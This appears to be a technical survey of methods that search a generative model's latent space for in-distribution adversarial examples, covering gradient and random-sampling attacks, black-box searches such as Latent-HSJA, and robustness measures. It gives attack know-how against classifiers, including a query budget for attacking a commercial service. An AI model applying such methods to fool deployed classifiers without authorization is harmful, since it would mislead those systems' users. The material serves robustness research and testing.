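# Searching the latent space of a generative model for in-distribution adversarial examples

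## In-distribution adversarial examples and how a generative model defines them

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. An adversarial example is in-distribution if it could also have turned up in the ordinary data, as another photograph of the same kind of thing. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so researchers use a generative model, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, as a stand-in. They search the images it can produce for one that is close to a given image and that the classifier mislabels.

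### Ordinary adversarial examples and why the data would not contain them

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples for deep networks. They found them by optimisation and described them as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe with a single step. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the cost that training minimises, for a network with weights $\theta$, an image $x$ and its label $y$. The recipe moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the cost:

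$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Changing each pixel of a photograph by at most $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label assigned by GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that these small changes add up. If a linear unit has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, this perturbation shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels.

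Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times, and after each repetition moves the image back inside an allowed region $S$, usually the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y))\right).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $L$ its loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_S$ the operation that moves a point back into $S$. Despite its name, the attack uses gradient ascent to raise the classifier's loss. The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) replaces the training images with perturbed versions and trains on those.

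Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training helps a good deal. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four robust classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, to generate test images. The best of the four correctly labelled 79.7% of unaltered images, and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with pixel changes of up to 4/255.

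Many of these altered images could never arise from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already called them "unlikely to occur naturally". Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give an example from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Certain background pixels have the same value in every image, so an attack that changes one of them produces an image of probability zero. Stutz and colleagues also tested which way ordinary attacks move an image, using a synthetic set of letters whose distribution they knew. The nearest legitimate image to each adversarial one was almost always the original, which showed that the attacks had moved nearly perpendicular to the data.

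Differences in dimension may explain why this is so easy. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. By one measure of effective dimension that Salvatore and colleagues use, natural images of a single class vary in about 10 directions, while the images that the standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060. A second measure gives about 20 for the natural images and at least 500 for the network's. An arbitrary small step in pixel space will therefore almost certainly leave the set of natural images, and it may well end in a region that the network assigns to another class.

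Stutz and colleagues also found misclassified images among those that the data distribution could produce, so leaving the distribution cannot fully explain adversarial examples. They regard these images as ordinary generalisation errors, of the kind that a large enough test set would contain. Errors outside the distribution need an attacker, but these can affect anyone who uses the classifier, which is why they should be looked for separately.

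### Generators, latent codes and inverters

A generator is a trained function $g$ that turns a latent code $z$, a vector of $d$ numbers, into an input $x = g(z)$. The codes usually come from a standard Gaussian distribution. Applying $g$ to random codes gives a distribution over images, which takes the place of the unknown one. The latent space, the space of all codes, has far fewer dimensions than the space of images. BigGAN, the generator that Reznik and colleagues search, turns 128 random numbers and a class vector into a 128 by 128 pixel colour image, which consists of 49,152 numbers.

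BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that estimates whether an image came from the training data or the generator. In the ideal case, the two networks reach an equilibrium where the generated distribution equals the real one and the discriminator outputs one half. But the usual convergence guarantees fail for actual neural networks, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

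A variational autoencoder jointly learns an encoder, which maps inputs to latent codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds each input from its code and serves as the generator. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) applies the method to tables rather than images by encoding a row, shifting its code and decoding the result.

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps. Its latent code can be defined in more than one way. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) uses the starting noise, which then passes through the full generative process. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) instead uses the compressed space of a diffusion model's autoencoder and skips the denoising. This takes less compute, but it weakens the claim that the resulting images are in-distribution, because an autoencoder learns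 to reproduce its input, and a shifted code may not decode to an image the diffusion model would be likely to produce.

Starting a search from a real photograph $x$ requires a latent code for it. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that provides one, but a standard GAN does not, so *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) uses an inverter $I$, a learned map from inputs to codes, and searches around the code $I(x)$. The search therefore starts from the reconstruction $g(I(x))$, which only approximates $x$. If the inverter is poor, the reconstruction can differ from $x$ by more than the perturbation under study.

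A class-conditional generator takes the desired class as a second input. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (Mirza and Osindero, 2014) introduced this idea for GANs. The generator can be thought of as a separate generator $g_i$ for each class $i$, so every image comes with an intended label. Without that label, a search can detect that the classifier's answer has changed but not whether the new answer is wrong.

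"Adversarial examples of generative models" can also mean inputs that make the generative model itself fail. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) alter the input to an autoencoder so that it reconstructs something else, and *ALMA* (2025) extends this work with stronger input perturbations. A search can also find latent codes from which a generator produces images unlike anything in its training data. That failure matters here mainly as a test of how well the generator stands in for the data distribution. From here on, the term refers to outputs of a generator that is working as intended but that another model, the classifier, misclassifies.

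### Three distances

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, supplied the definitions that organise the subject. Let $x = g(z)$ be a generated image and $f$ a classifier. The in-distribution robustness of $f$ at $x$ is the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label:

$$r_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = \min_{r} \|g(z+r) - x\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(x).$$

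The shift $r$ applies to the latent code, but the formula measures the distance between images. Unconstrained robustness drops the generator and allows any change to the pixels:

$$r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x) = \min_{r} \|r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) \neq f(x).$$

Every change that the first formula allows is also available to the second, so $r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x) \leq r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ always holds. Latent robustness measures the change in the code itself:

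$$r_Z(z) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(g(z)).$$

The first and third formulas let $z + r$ be any code. A Gaussian gives every code some probability density, so even a code far outside the usual range counts as in-distribution under the definition. Practical searches limit the codes, and the experimenter decides how improbable an image can be and still count as in-distribution. In 128 dimensions, a Gaussian code has a typical length of about 11.3, and Reznik and colleagues shrink any code longer than 11.5 to that length. Stutz and colleagues, whose learned generators use codes of ten numbers, keep each number between −2 and 2.

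### A worked example on a circle

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a generator that maps a single latent number to a point in the plane, $g(z) = (\cos 2\pi z, \sin 2\pi z)$. All its outputs lie on a circle of radius 1, so the circle represents the natural images and the rest of the plane represents everything else.

Start at $z = 0$, where $x = (1, 0)$. Take a classifier that assigns label A where the first coordinate is at least 0.809 and label B where it is lower. The number 0.809 is the cosine of 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn, so the label changes as the code passes $z = 0.1$, and $r_Z = 0.1$. The output at that code is $(0.809, 0.588)$, and its straight-line distance from $(1, 0)$ is

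$$r_{\mathrm{in}} = \sqrt{0.191^2 + 0.588^2} = 0.618.$$

An attacker who may leave the circle has a shorter way. Moving straight left from $(1, 0)$ reaches the boundary at $(0.809, 0)$, after a distance of $r_{\mathrm{unc}} = 0.191$, less than a third of $r_{\mathrm{in}}$. (The label changes just past these points, so the three values are limits.)

The point $(0.809, 0)$ lies inside the circle, where the generator produces nothing. The nearest point on the circle is the starting point, $(1, 0)$, and the step from there to $(0.809, 0)$ was at a right angle to the circle. Stutz and colleagues observed the same pattern in their images of letters. Zhao and colleagues illustrate a similar case with data along a curve and a horizontal decision boundary. The nearest natural error lies some way along the curve, whereas a search in input space may end at a point directly above the start, off the curve.

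Distance in latent space depends on how the generator lays out its codes. A generator that went round the circle ten times more slowly would produce the same points and have the same $r_{\mathrm{in}}$, but its $r_Z$ would be 1 instead of 0.1. Codes that are far apart can also give the same output, as $z = 0.1$ and $z = 1.1$ do. A latent perturbation of 0.1 can therefore change the output by different amounts in different generators, and only the image itself shows how much it changed.

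### When a changed label is an error

None of the three distances depends on the true class. If the true class on the circle changes from A to B where the first coordinate passes 0, the point at 36 degrees still belongs to A and the classifier is wrong about it. If the true class changes at 0.809 instead, the classifier makes no mistakes, but $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ is still 0.618. Fawzi and colleagues note that this is convenient, since a definition that uses only the predicted label lets a program estimate $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ on unlabelled generated images. But a small $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ does not prove that the classifier is wrong, because the image may be near a true border between classes.

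Stutz and colleagues close this gap with a condition on the truth. For an image $x$ with label $y$, a perturbed version $\tilde{x}$ is an on-manifold adversarial example (their term for an in-distribution one) if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every other class } y'.$$

Here $p$ is the true data distribution, so the original class must remain the most probable one. The paper's example is a handwritten 5. If the search thickens a stroke and the classifier then labels the image a 6, the search has found an error. But if the search bends the 5 until the image is more likely to be a 6, that label is correct and the image is not an adversarial example.

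The condition can't be checked directly outside synthetic data, because $p$ is unknown. Stutz and colleagues train a separate encoder and decoder for each class and assume that a decoder trained only on 5s produces only 5s. This is plausible for small shifts, though they acknowledge that their learned decoders sometimes produce images outside the true data distribution, such as an irregular "A". This problem doesn't arise when the generative process is known, and *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes latent perturbations under such a process that change the prediction but not the true label. Photographs have no known generative process, so the remaining option is to ask people to judge them.

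Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, build the truth into a measure for a whole distribution. A class-conditional generator draws class $i$ with probability $p_i$ and then an image $x$ from $g_i$. Writing $f^*$ for the true labelling, they define the in-distribution adversarial risk at distance $\epsilon$ as

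$$\Pr_{(x,i)}\left[\exists\, z' : \ \|g_i(z') - x\| \leq \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(g_i(z')) \neq f^*(g_i(z'))\right].$$

This is the share of images that lie within $\epsilon$ of a misclassified generated image of the same class. An image that the classifier already gets wrong also counts, because its distance from itself is zero.

If the points are spread evenly around the circle, with true class A on the right half and B on the left, the classifier whose border is at 0.809 mislabels the points between 36 and 90 degrees on either side. Its plain error rate is therefore 108/360, or 30%. At $\epsilon = 0.313$, the straight-line distance that spans 18 degrees of arc, every A point beyond 18 degrees is within $\epsilon$ of a mislabeled point, and the risk is 40%. At $\epsilon = 0.618$, this is true of every A point, and the risk is 50%. Increasing $\epsilon$ further doesn't raise the risk,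 because the classifier makes no mistakes on class B.

### Which way a search errs

All these quantities depend on the best choice among infinitely many codes, but a computer can try only some of them. Zhao and colleagues sample codes at random from a range that they widen step by step until the classifier's answer changes. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, run PGD on the latent code and call the perturbations they find "approximately minimum". Either kind of search can miss the nearest error, so the measured robustness can be too high but not too low.

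Because $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a minimum, the distance to any generated image with a different label is an upper bound on it. If a search on the circle returned $z = 0.15$, the corresponding distance would be 0.908, so $r_{\mathrm{in}} \leq 0.908$, though this bound is loose. If a search finds valid examples within $\epsilon$ for 30 of 100 test images, then at least 30 of those images have one, which counts towards a lower bound on the risk. An example is valid if the data could plausibly produce the image and its true class is unchanged. If the true class has changed, a correct answer would be recorded as an error, which would make the count too high.

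A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. In the circle example, suppose the classifier uses the first coordinate, $\cos 2\pi z$, as its score for class A. The derivative of this score with respect to the code $z$ is $-2\pi \sin 2\pi z$, which is zero at $z = 0$. A gradient search that starts there never moves, although a misclassified point lies just beyond $z = 0.1$. The gradient in the plane is not zero, so the ordinary attack goes straight to the boundary. A small random change to $z$ before the first step would prevent this particular failure.

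Failures with real generators are harder to diagnose. Zhang and colleagues limit the distance between images rather than codes. PGD does not suit this constraint because there is no simple way to move a code back until its image lies within $\epsilon$. They instead minimise the image distance plus $\lambda$ times an adversarial loss, and warn that a bad starting code or a badly chosen $\lambda$ can make the search miss examples that exist. Ordinary attacks can also miss examples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the measured robust accuracy as an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower.

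This asymmetry makes it hard to compare robustness with and without the in-distribution constraint. Stutz and colleagues found in-distribution examples significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones, and Zhang and colleagues measured much higher robustness with the constraint than without it. A gap in this direction is expected, because $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ can never exceed $r_{\mathrm{in}}$. Neither measurement shows how much of the gap comes from the classifier and how much from a weaker search. The theorems of Fawzi and colleagues can't separate the two either, because they also bound $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ from above.

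## Random sampling in the latent space

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh ran their random search of the latent space on handwritten digits, photographs of buildings and English sentences. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on almost any system. But it is poor at finding the nearest error in a space of 64 or more dimensions.

### How the search works

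The generator comes from a Wasserstein GAN. Its discriminator, called a critic, gives each image a score instead of a probability of being real, and the generator learns to close the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. This makes training more stable. The latent codes have 64 numbers for digits, 128 for buildings and 100 for sentences.

Zhao and colleagues train the inverter $I$ separately, by minimising

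$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|g(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|z - I(g(z))\|.$$

The first term is small when the generator can reconstruct real images from the inverter's codes. The second is small when the inverter can recover codes from the images generated from them, which keeps the inverter's codes close to the Gaussian the generator was trained on. For images, both terms have equal weight ($\lambda = 1$).

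The basic algorithm, iterative stochastic search, then looks for the code closest to $I(x)$ that changes the answer:

1. Record the classifier's answer $f(x)$, compute $I(x)$ and set the radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw $N$ random steps with lengths between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, add each one to $I(x)$, decode the results and classify them.
3. If every answer equals $f(x)$, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and return to step 2.
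4. Otherwise, return the image whose code is closest to $I(x)$.

The radius step $\Delta r$ was 0.01, with 5,000 draws per shell for images and 100 for sentences. A second algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range of distances. If any draws change the answer, it lowers the upper limit to the distance of the closest one. If none do, it moves the lower limit halfway towards the upper limit. Once the two limits nearly meet, it searches inwards in thin shells until several in a row contain no draws that change the answer. It gave similar results about four times faster.

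Both algorithms compare new predictions with $f(x)$, not with the classifier's prediction for the reconstruction $g(I(x))$. If the reconstruction alone changes the prediction, the search stops almost immediately, and the tiny distance it returns reflects the inverter's error.

Gradient attacks don't work on several of the systems that Zhao and colleagues tested. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has an output that is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Sentences are made of discrete words, which can't be changed slightly, but a small step in the latent space is possible, and the decoder turns the new code into a whole sentence. Google Translate, which they queried in October 2017, gives outside users only its translations. Because it also has no class labels, they searched for English sentences with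 two verbs whose German translations had only one. Starting from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", the search found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation omitted "eating".

### What the distances showed

Zhao and colleagues compared classifiers by the average latent distance to the adversarial examples found, using 100 test digits and 1,260 test sentences. The sentence task was textual entailment, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

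| Task | Classifier | Average latent distance | Share of inputs where this classifier's distance was largest | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest (5 trees) | 1.24 | 22% | 90.45% |
| Digits | LeNet, a small neural network | 1.61 | 78% | 98.71% |
| Entailment | Word embeddings | 0.12 | 15% | 62.04% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 0.14 | 18% | 69.60% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 66% | 89.04% |

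In both tasks, fooling the more accurate classifier required the larger change. Average distance also correlated strongly with test accuracy across 80 digit classifiers that differed in layer sizes, regularisation and amount of training data. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method could evaluate a classifier without labelled data.

They also ran a pilot study with human respondents. For 20 digit images, two of each digit, they generated one adversarial example against each classifier and collected 13 responses to each question. Respondents said the examples looked handwritten in 88% of answers for the random forest and 71% for LeNet, and chose the random forest's example as closer to the original in 87% of answers. In 78% of answers, respondents found the changes against LeNet more natural than those made by the single-step gradient attack, though the appearance of that attack's changes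 depends heavily on its step size. The entailment pilot used 20 sentence pairs with four responses per question. Respondents found 86% of the LSTM examples grammatical and 81% similar to the original, compared with 78% and 58% of the TreeLSTM examples.

So the latent distances roughly match what people see, at least for two classifiers and 20 digits. But the respondents weren't asked which digit each image showed, so the pilot results can't be used to separate classifier errors from changes in the true class.

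### From latent distance to robustness

Latent distance correlates with accuracy across the 80 classifiers, but this doesn't show that it measures in-distribution robustness, because no independent measurement of their robustness exists. Some correlation with accuracy would arise even if latent distance were unrelated to robustness, since random sampling finds an error sooner when a classifier mislabels a larger share of the latent space.

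Some of the changed answers were probably correct. A classifier with 62% accuracy is often wrong before the search begins, and in one published entailment example the search corrected it. The premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods". The true label is neutral, but the word-embedding classifier called the pair a contradiction. When the search changed "in the woods" to "at the woods", the classifier switched to neutral, which is presumably still the right label. In the building photographs, the search may instead have changed the true label. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. If the new image does show a tower, the classifier, which was 71.3% accurate on this two-way task, answered correctly.

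Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small perturbations preserve an image's class, and that larger ones sometimes don't. They reply that this happens with classifiers that need much larger changes before their predictions change, and that needing larger changes still makes those classifiers better. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it does not show that the classifiers misclassified the individual images.

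Latent distances also depend on how each generator arranges its latent space, so the distances of 1.61 for LeNet and 0.26 for TreeLSTM don't show that digit classifiers are more robust than entailment classifiers.

### The cost of random draws

Random sampling overstates latent robustness $r_Z$ by a wide margin when the latent space has many dimensions. Suppose the latent space has 100 dimensions and the classifier's answer changes at a flat boundary whose nearest point is at distance 1. Then $r_Z = 1$. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every coordinate has a typical length of $0.2 \times \sqrt{100} = 2$, twice the distance needed. But nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. To cross it, the noise must reach five standard deviations in one particular direction, and the probability of this is

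$$\Phi(-1/0.2) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A batch of 5,000 draws therefore yields about 0.0014 hits on average, or one hit in every 700 batches. With a standard deviation of 0.4 the probability rises to $\Phi(-2.5) \approx 0.0062$, and the same 5,000 draws yield about 31 hits. These steps have a typical length of 4, though, so the search reports a distance several times the true one.

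Iterative stochastic search does somewhat better because it draws a fresh batch from every thin shell, so its chance of finding an error accumulates across shells. If the directions are uniformly random and the nearest error is at distance 1, it will typically find its first error at a distance of about 2.5, after roughly 1.2 million queries. With the 100 draws per shell used for sentences, it will stop at about 3.

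The assumption of a flat boundary favors random sampling, because half of the space lies beyond such a boundary. Random sampling takes longer to find errors that occupy only a small region. The sampled distance therefore depends on the size of the error region as well as its position, so two classifiers whose nearest errors are equally far away can get different scores. This makes random latent noise a weak attack, and the gradient search in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* found perceptually smaller changes than Zhao's sampling had.

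### Guided searches that need only answers

A search without gradients can still be guided, and software testers often guide it towards other classes. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) encode an image, take one step towards the code of an image from another class, and decode the result. They use many such target images to probe many directions, and found more failures than three earlier latent-space testing methods with matched budgets. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared mixing latent codes with randomly truncating them, on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. Mixing, with a binary search to tune the mixture, exposed more faults, and the images were also more valid and more diverse. Moving towards another class makes a change of true class more likely, so Duan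 and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not a definite error. CMA-Search, an evolutionary method, uses no target image and instead shifts its sampling towards the candidates that did best.

A search can also estimate a direction by sampling at the classifier's decision boundary. About half of all small steps from the boundary fall on each side, so labels alone are enough to estimate its orientation. Far from the boundary, almost every random draw gets the same label, which gives the search no information about direction. HopSkipJump, an attack on pixels, therefore samples at the boundary. It starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to the wanted class and uses binary search to find the boundary between that image and the source image. It then averages the random steps that stay in the wanted class to estimate a direction, and repeats the process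 closer and closer to the source.

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, applied this procedure in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic faces. Their method, Latent-HSJA, encodes a source face and a target face, then moves the target's code towards the source's while the classifier still assigns the target's label. They tested it against a gender classifier and a classifier of 307 identities, using 100 faces for each task. They measured visual difference with LPIPS, a learned measure on which 0 means that two images look identical.

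After 500 queries on the gender task, Latent-HSJA had reached an LPIPS of 0.066, compared with 0.484 for the pixel attack. By 20,000 queries the two were nearly equal, at 0.036 and 0.037. On the identity task, the pixel attack was ahead by 20,000 queries, at 0.029 compared with 0.049 for Latent-HSJA. The latent search quickly gets the coarse features of the face right, while the pixel attack has more freedom to shrink the remaining difference. The comparison is biased toward the latent search because Na and colleagues measured its changes from the encoder's reconstruction of the source face, which leaves out the encoder's own error.

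They also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recognition service, with the company's permission. Each attack took about 20,000 queries, or about $20 at the quoted price of a tenth of a cent per query. The 1.2 million queries of the flat-boundary example would cost about $1,200. The five attacks ended at an average LPIPS of 0.125, a much more visible change.

It is less clear that these faces are in-distribution. StyleGAN2 normally feeds one vector of 512 numbers to all of its layers, but Latent-HSJA adjusts 18 separate vectors, a combination that ordinary sampling never produces. Na and colleagues note that a face is sometimes unusable even when its code is very close to the source's. They also tried random sampling, with a generator trained on a separate collection of faces. The identity classifier's labels for 1,000 random faces included 183 of its 307 people. After 80,000 faces,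 they included 305 people, 200 of them with over 90% confidence. Na and colleagues don't count these faces as adversarial examples, because a random face may really resemble the person named, but they suggest using them as starting points.

*Latent Geometric Chords* deliberately gives up the generator's range. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, encode a photograph $x_0$ as $z_s$, search for a new code $z$, and query the classifier with

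$$x_0 + g(z) - g(z_s).$$

The method adds only the difference between two decoded images (the chord) to the photograph, so the photograph keeps its fine detail. The search follows a semicircle in the latent space between $z_s$ and the last boundary point, which guarantees that the latent distance never grows.

Khine and colleagues prove that the set of all possible chords has dimension at most $2k$, where $k$ is the dimension of the latent space, and present this as a larger search space. For any one photograph, however, $z_s$ is fixed, so the reachable images are the decoder's outputs all shifted by the same amount, and their dimension is no higher than that of the outputs themselves. The benefit of using chords more likely comes from cancelling the reconstruction error. When they decoded the new code directly, the images were blurred and had distorted colours.

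On face identities, the method reached an LPIPS of 0.0029 after 10,000 queries, against 0.053 for Latent-HSJA. On gender, it did worse after 1,000 queries, at 0.111 against 0.052. The Latent-HSJA figures are identical to those of Na and colleagues, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same classifier and images. Even if they were, their results measure different things, because the sum of a photograph and a chord is not guaranteed to be an image the generator could produce. The decoder here also belongs to a plain autoencoder, which has no distribution over codes. Such an example gives an upper bound on unconstrained robustness $r_{\mathrm{unc}}$ but supports no certain conclusion about $r_{\mathrm{in}}$.

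### How near and how often

All of these searches look for a near error. Someone who uses a classifier without facing an attacker may care more about how often errors occur, and the two can come apart: a tiny pocket of errors at distance 1 gives the same $r_Z$ as the flat boundary but a far smaller chance of failure. In a latent space, that chance is

$$p = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[f(g(z+\epsilon)) \neq f(g(z))\right].$$

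*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, which here is $1 - p$. Most such work perturbs pixels, although *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, names two studies that instead use changes such as rotation. Latent codes, however, fit the mathematical assumptions well. For example, *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) assumes Gaussian inputs, which is unrealistic for photographs but holds by construction for the latent codes of most generators.

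Plain sampling gives an unbiased estimate of $p$, with a relative error of $\sqrt{(1-p)/(Np)}$ after $N$ draws. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability of $10^{-5}$ to within 10% takes about 10 million draws. Estimating the flat-boundary example's probability of 2.9 in 10 million to the same precision would take about 350 million.

One remedy is to approach the rare event in stages. In the same example, about a tenth of the draws get more than 0.26 of the way to the boundary, about a tenth of those get beyond 0.47, and so on. Seven stages reach the boundary, and the product of their probabilities estimates $p$. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied one such method, adaptive multi-level splitting, to neural networks. The method also produces failing inputs.

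Staging requires a score that shows how close each draw is to failing, which a label alone doesn't provide. Wang and colleagues replace a handmade score with one learned from examples of failures and non-failures. On perturbed MNIST digits with a true failure rate of 0.403%, the learned score gave estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, while the standard method gave 0.96%. Their latent space comes from an encoder that measures images but can't generate them, so the failures are perturbed digits that may not be in-distribution. The method also needs known failures to learn from.

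Importance sampling draws from a different distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and weights each failure by $p(z)/q(z)$ to correct for the change. If the noise in the flat-boundary example is centred on the nearest boundary point, half of all draws are failures, and 5,000 draws estimate $p$ to within about 3%. Finding a nearby failure first therefore greatly reduces the number of draws needed to estimate how often failures occur. But if there is a second, identical boundary on the opposite side, the shifted noise will practically never reach it, and the estimate will settle at half the true value with no sign that anything is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

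Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, ran importance sampling in the latent space of a normalizing flow, a generator that can be inverted exactly, to estimate how often simulated vehicles fail rather than how often a classifier errs. For an F-16 that must pull out of a dive, the better of their two latent methods used 300,000 samples. The same method without the flow used 895,000 and missed almost all the failures. The latent method's estimate was still 61% too low, even though repeated runs agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point. Its estimate was 48% too high for a ground robot and 4% too low for a racing car. Only a separate set of up to ten million plain simulations revealed these errors, so consistent answers from such a method are weak evidence that it has found every kind of failure. *Diffusion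 Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore scores generated failures both on how many are real collisions and on coverage, the range of true failures they capture.

Frequency can also yield a bound in the direction that searches cannot give. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomized smoothing, a technique of Cohen and colleagues from 2019, to latent codes. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to a code many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least $p_A > 1/2$, it cannot change within a latent distance of

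$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Suppose 5,000 draws at $\sigma = 0.2$ all give the same answer. Then, with 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 0.9986 and the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within a radius $R$ of about 0.6. The original classifier could still have an adversarial example at any distance.

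## Gradient descent search in the latent space

A gradient search computes the direction in which the classifier's loss rises fastest and moves the latent code that way, so it wastes far fewer steps than random sampling. But it needs the weights of both the classifier and the generator, so it can't be used on commercial services or random forests, which random sampling can attack.

### How the gradient reaches the latent code

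Let $x = g(z)$ be an image of $n$ numbers generated from a code of $d$ numbers, and let $J$ be the $n \times d$ matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $z$, called its Jacobian. Column $j$ of $J$ describes how the whole image changes as the $j$-th latent number increases. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z L(f(g(z)), y) = J^{\top}\, \nabla_x L(f(x), y).$$

An ordinary attack follows the pixel gradient $\nabla_x L$. Multiplying this gradient by $J^{\top}$ takes its dot product with each column of $J$, so the $j$-th entry of the result is the rate at which the loss rises as the $j$-th latent coordinate increases. The multiplication removes any part of the pixel gradient that is orthogonal to all $d$ columns.

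*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same effect in attacks that use a classifier's gradients to reconstruct images like those in its private training data. The pixel gradients were very noisy, and backpropagating them through the generator removed the parts that pointed away from the images it can produce. A latent step of size $\alpha$ moves the image by approximately $\alpha J J^{\top} \nabla_x L$. The search therefore also favours the directions the generator stretches most, even if the loss rises faster along others.

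In the earlier circle example, the classifier's score for class A is the first coordinate, so its gradient in the plane is $(1, 0)$ everywhere. At $z = 0.05$, 18 degrees around the circle, the Jacobian is $2\pi(-0.309,\ 0.951)$, so the latent gradient is $-1.94$. The component of the plane gradient tangent to the circle has only 31% of the gradient's length at this point, and it is zero at $z = 0$.

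Well-trained classifiers may often be in a similar position, according to an argument by Stutz and colleagues. If a classifier has the same low loss on every natural image near $x$, the loss doesn't change along the surface of natural images there, so its gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Stutz and colleagues use this to explain why ordinary attacks move off the surface. It also means the latent gradient is weakest where the classifier performs best, which is one reason to expect latent searches to be difficult. In the inversion attacks, only a small part of the pixel gradient lay along the generator's surface throughout the search, but that part was enough to keep raising the classifier's confidence.

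### Limiting each latent number

Stutz and colleagues encode an image as $z$ and look for the shift $\zeta$ that solves

$$\max_{\zeta}\ L(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad |\zeta_j| \leq 0.3 \ \text{ for every } j,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder for the image's own class. The limit is easy to enforce: whenever a coordinate of $\zeta$ passes 0.3 in either direction, the search sets it back to 0.3. Each run starts at a random point in this box and takes up to 40 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. It stops as soon as the label changes. Each of 2,500 test images gets five runs.

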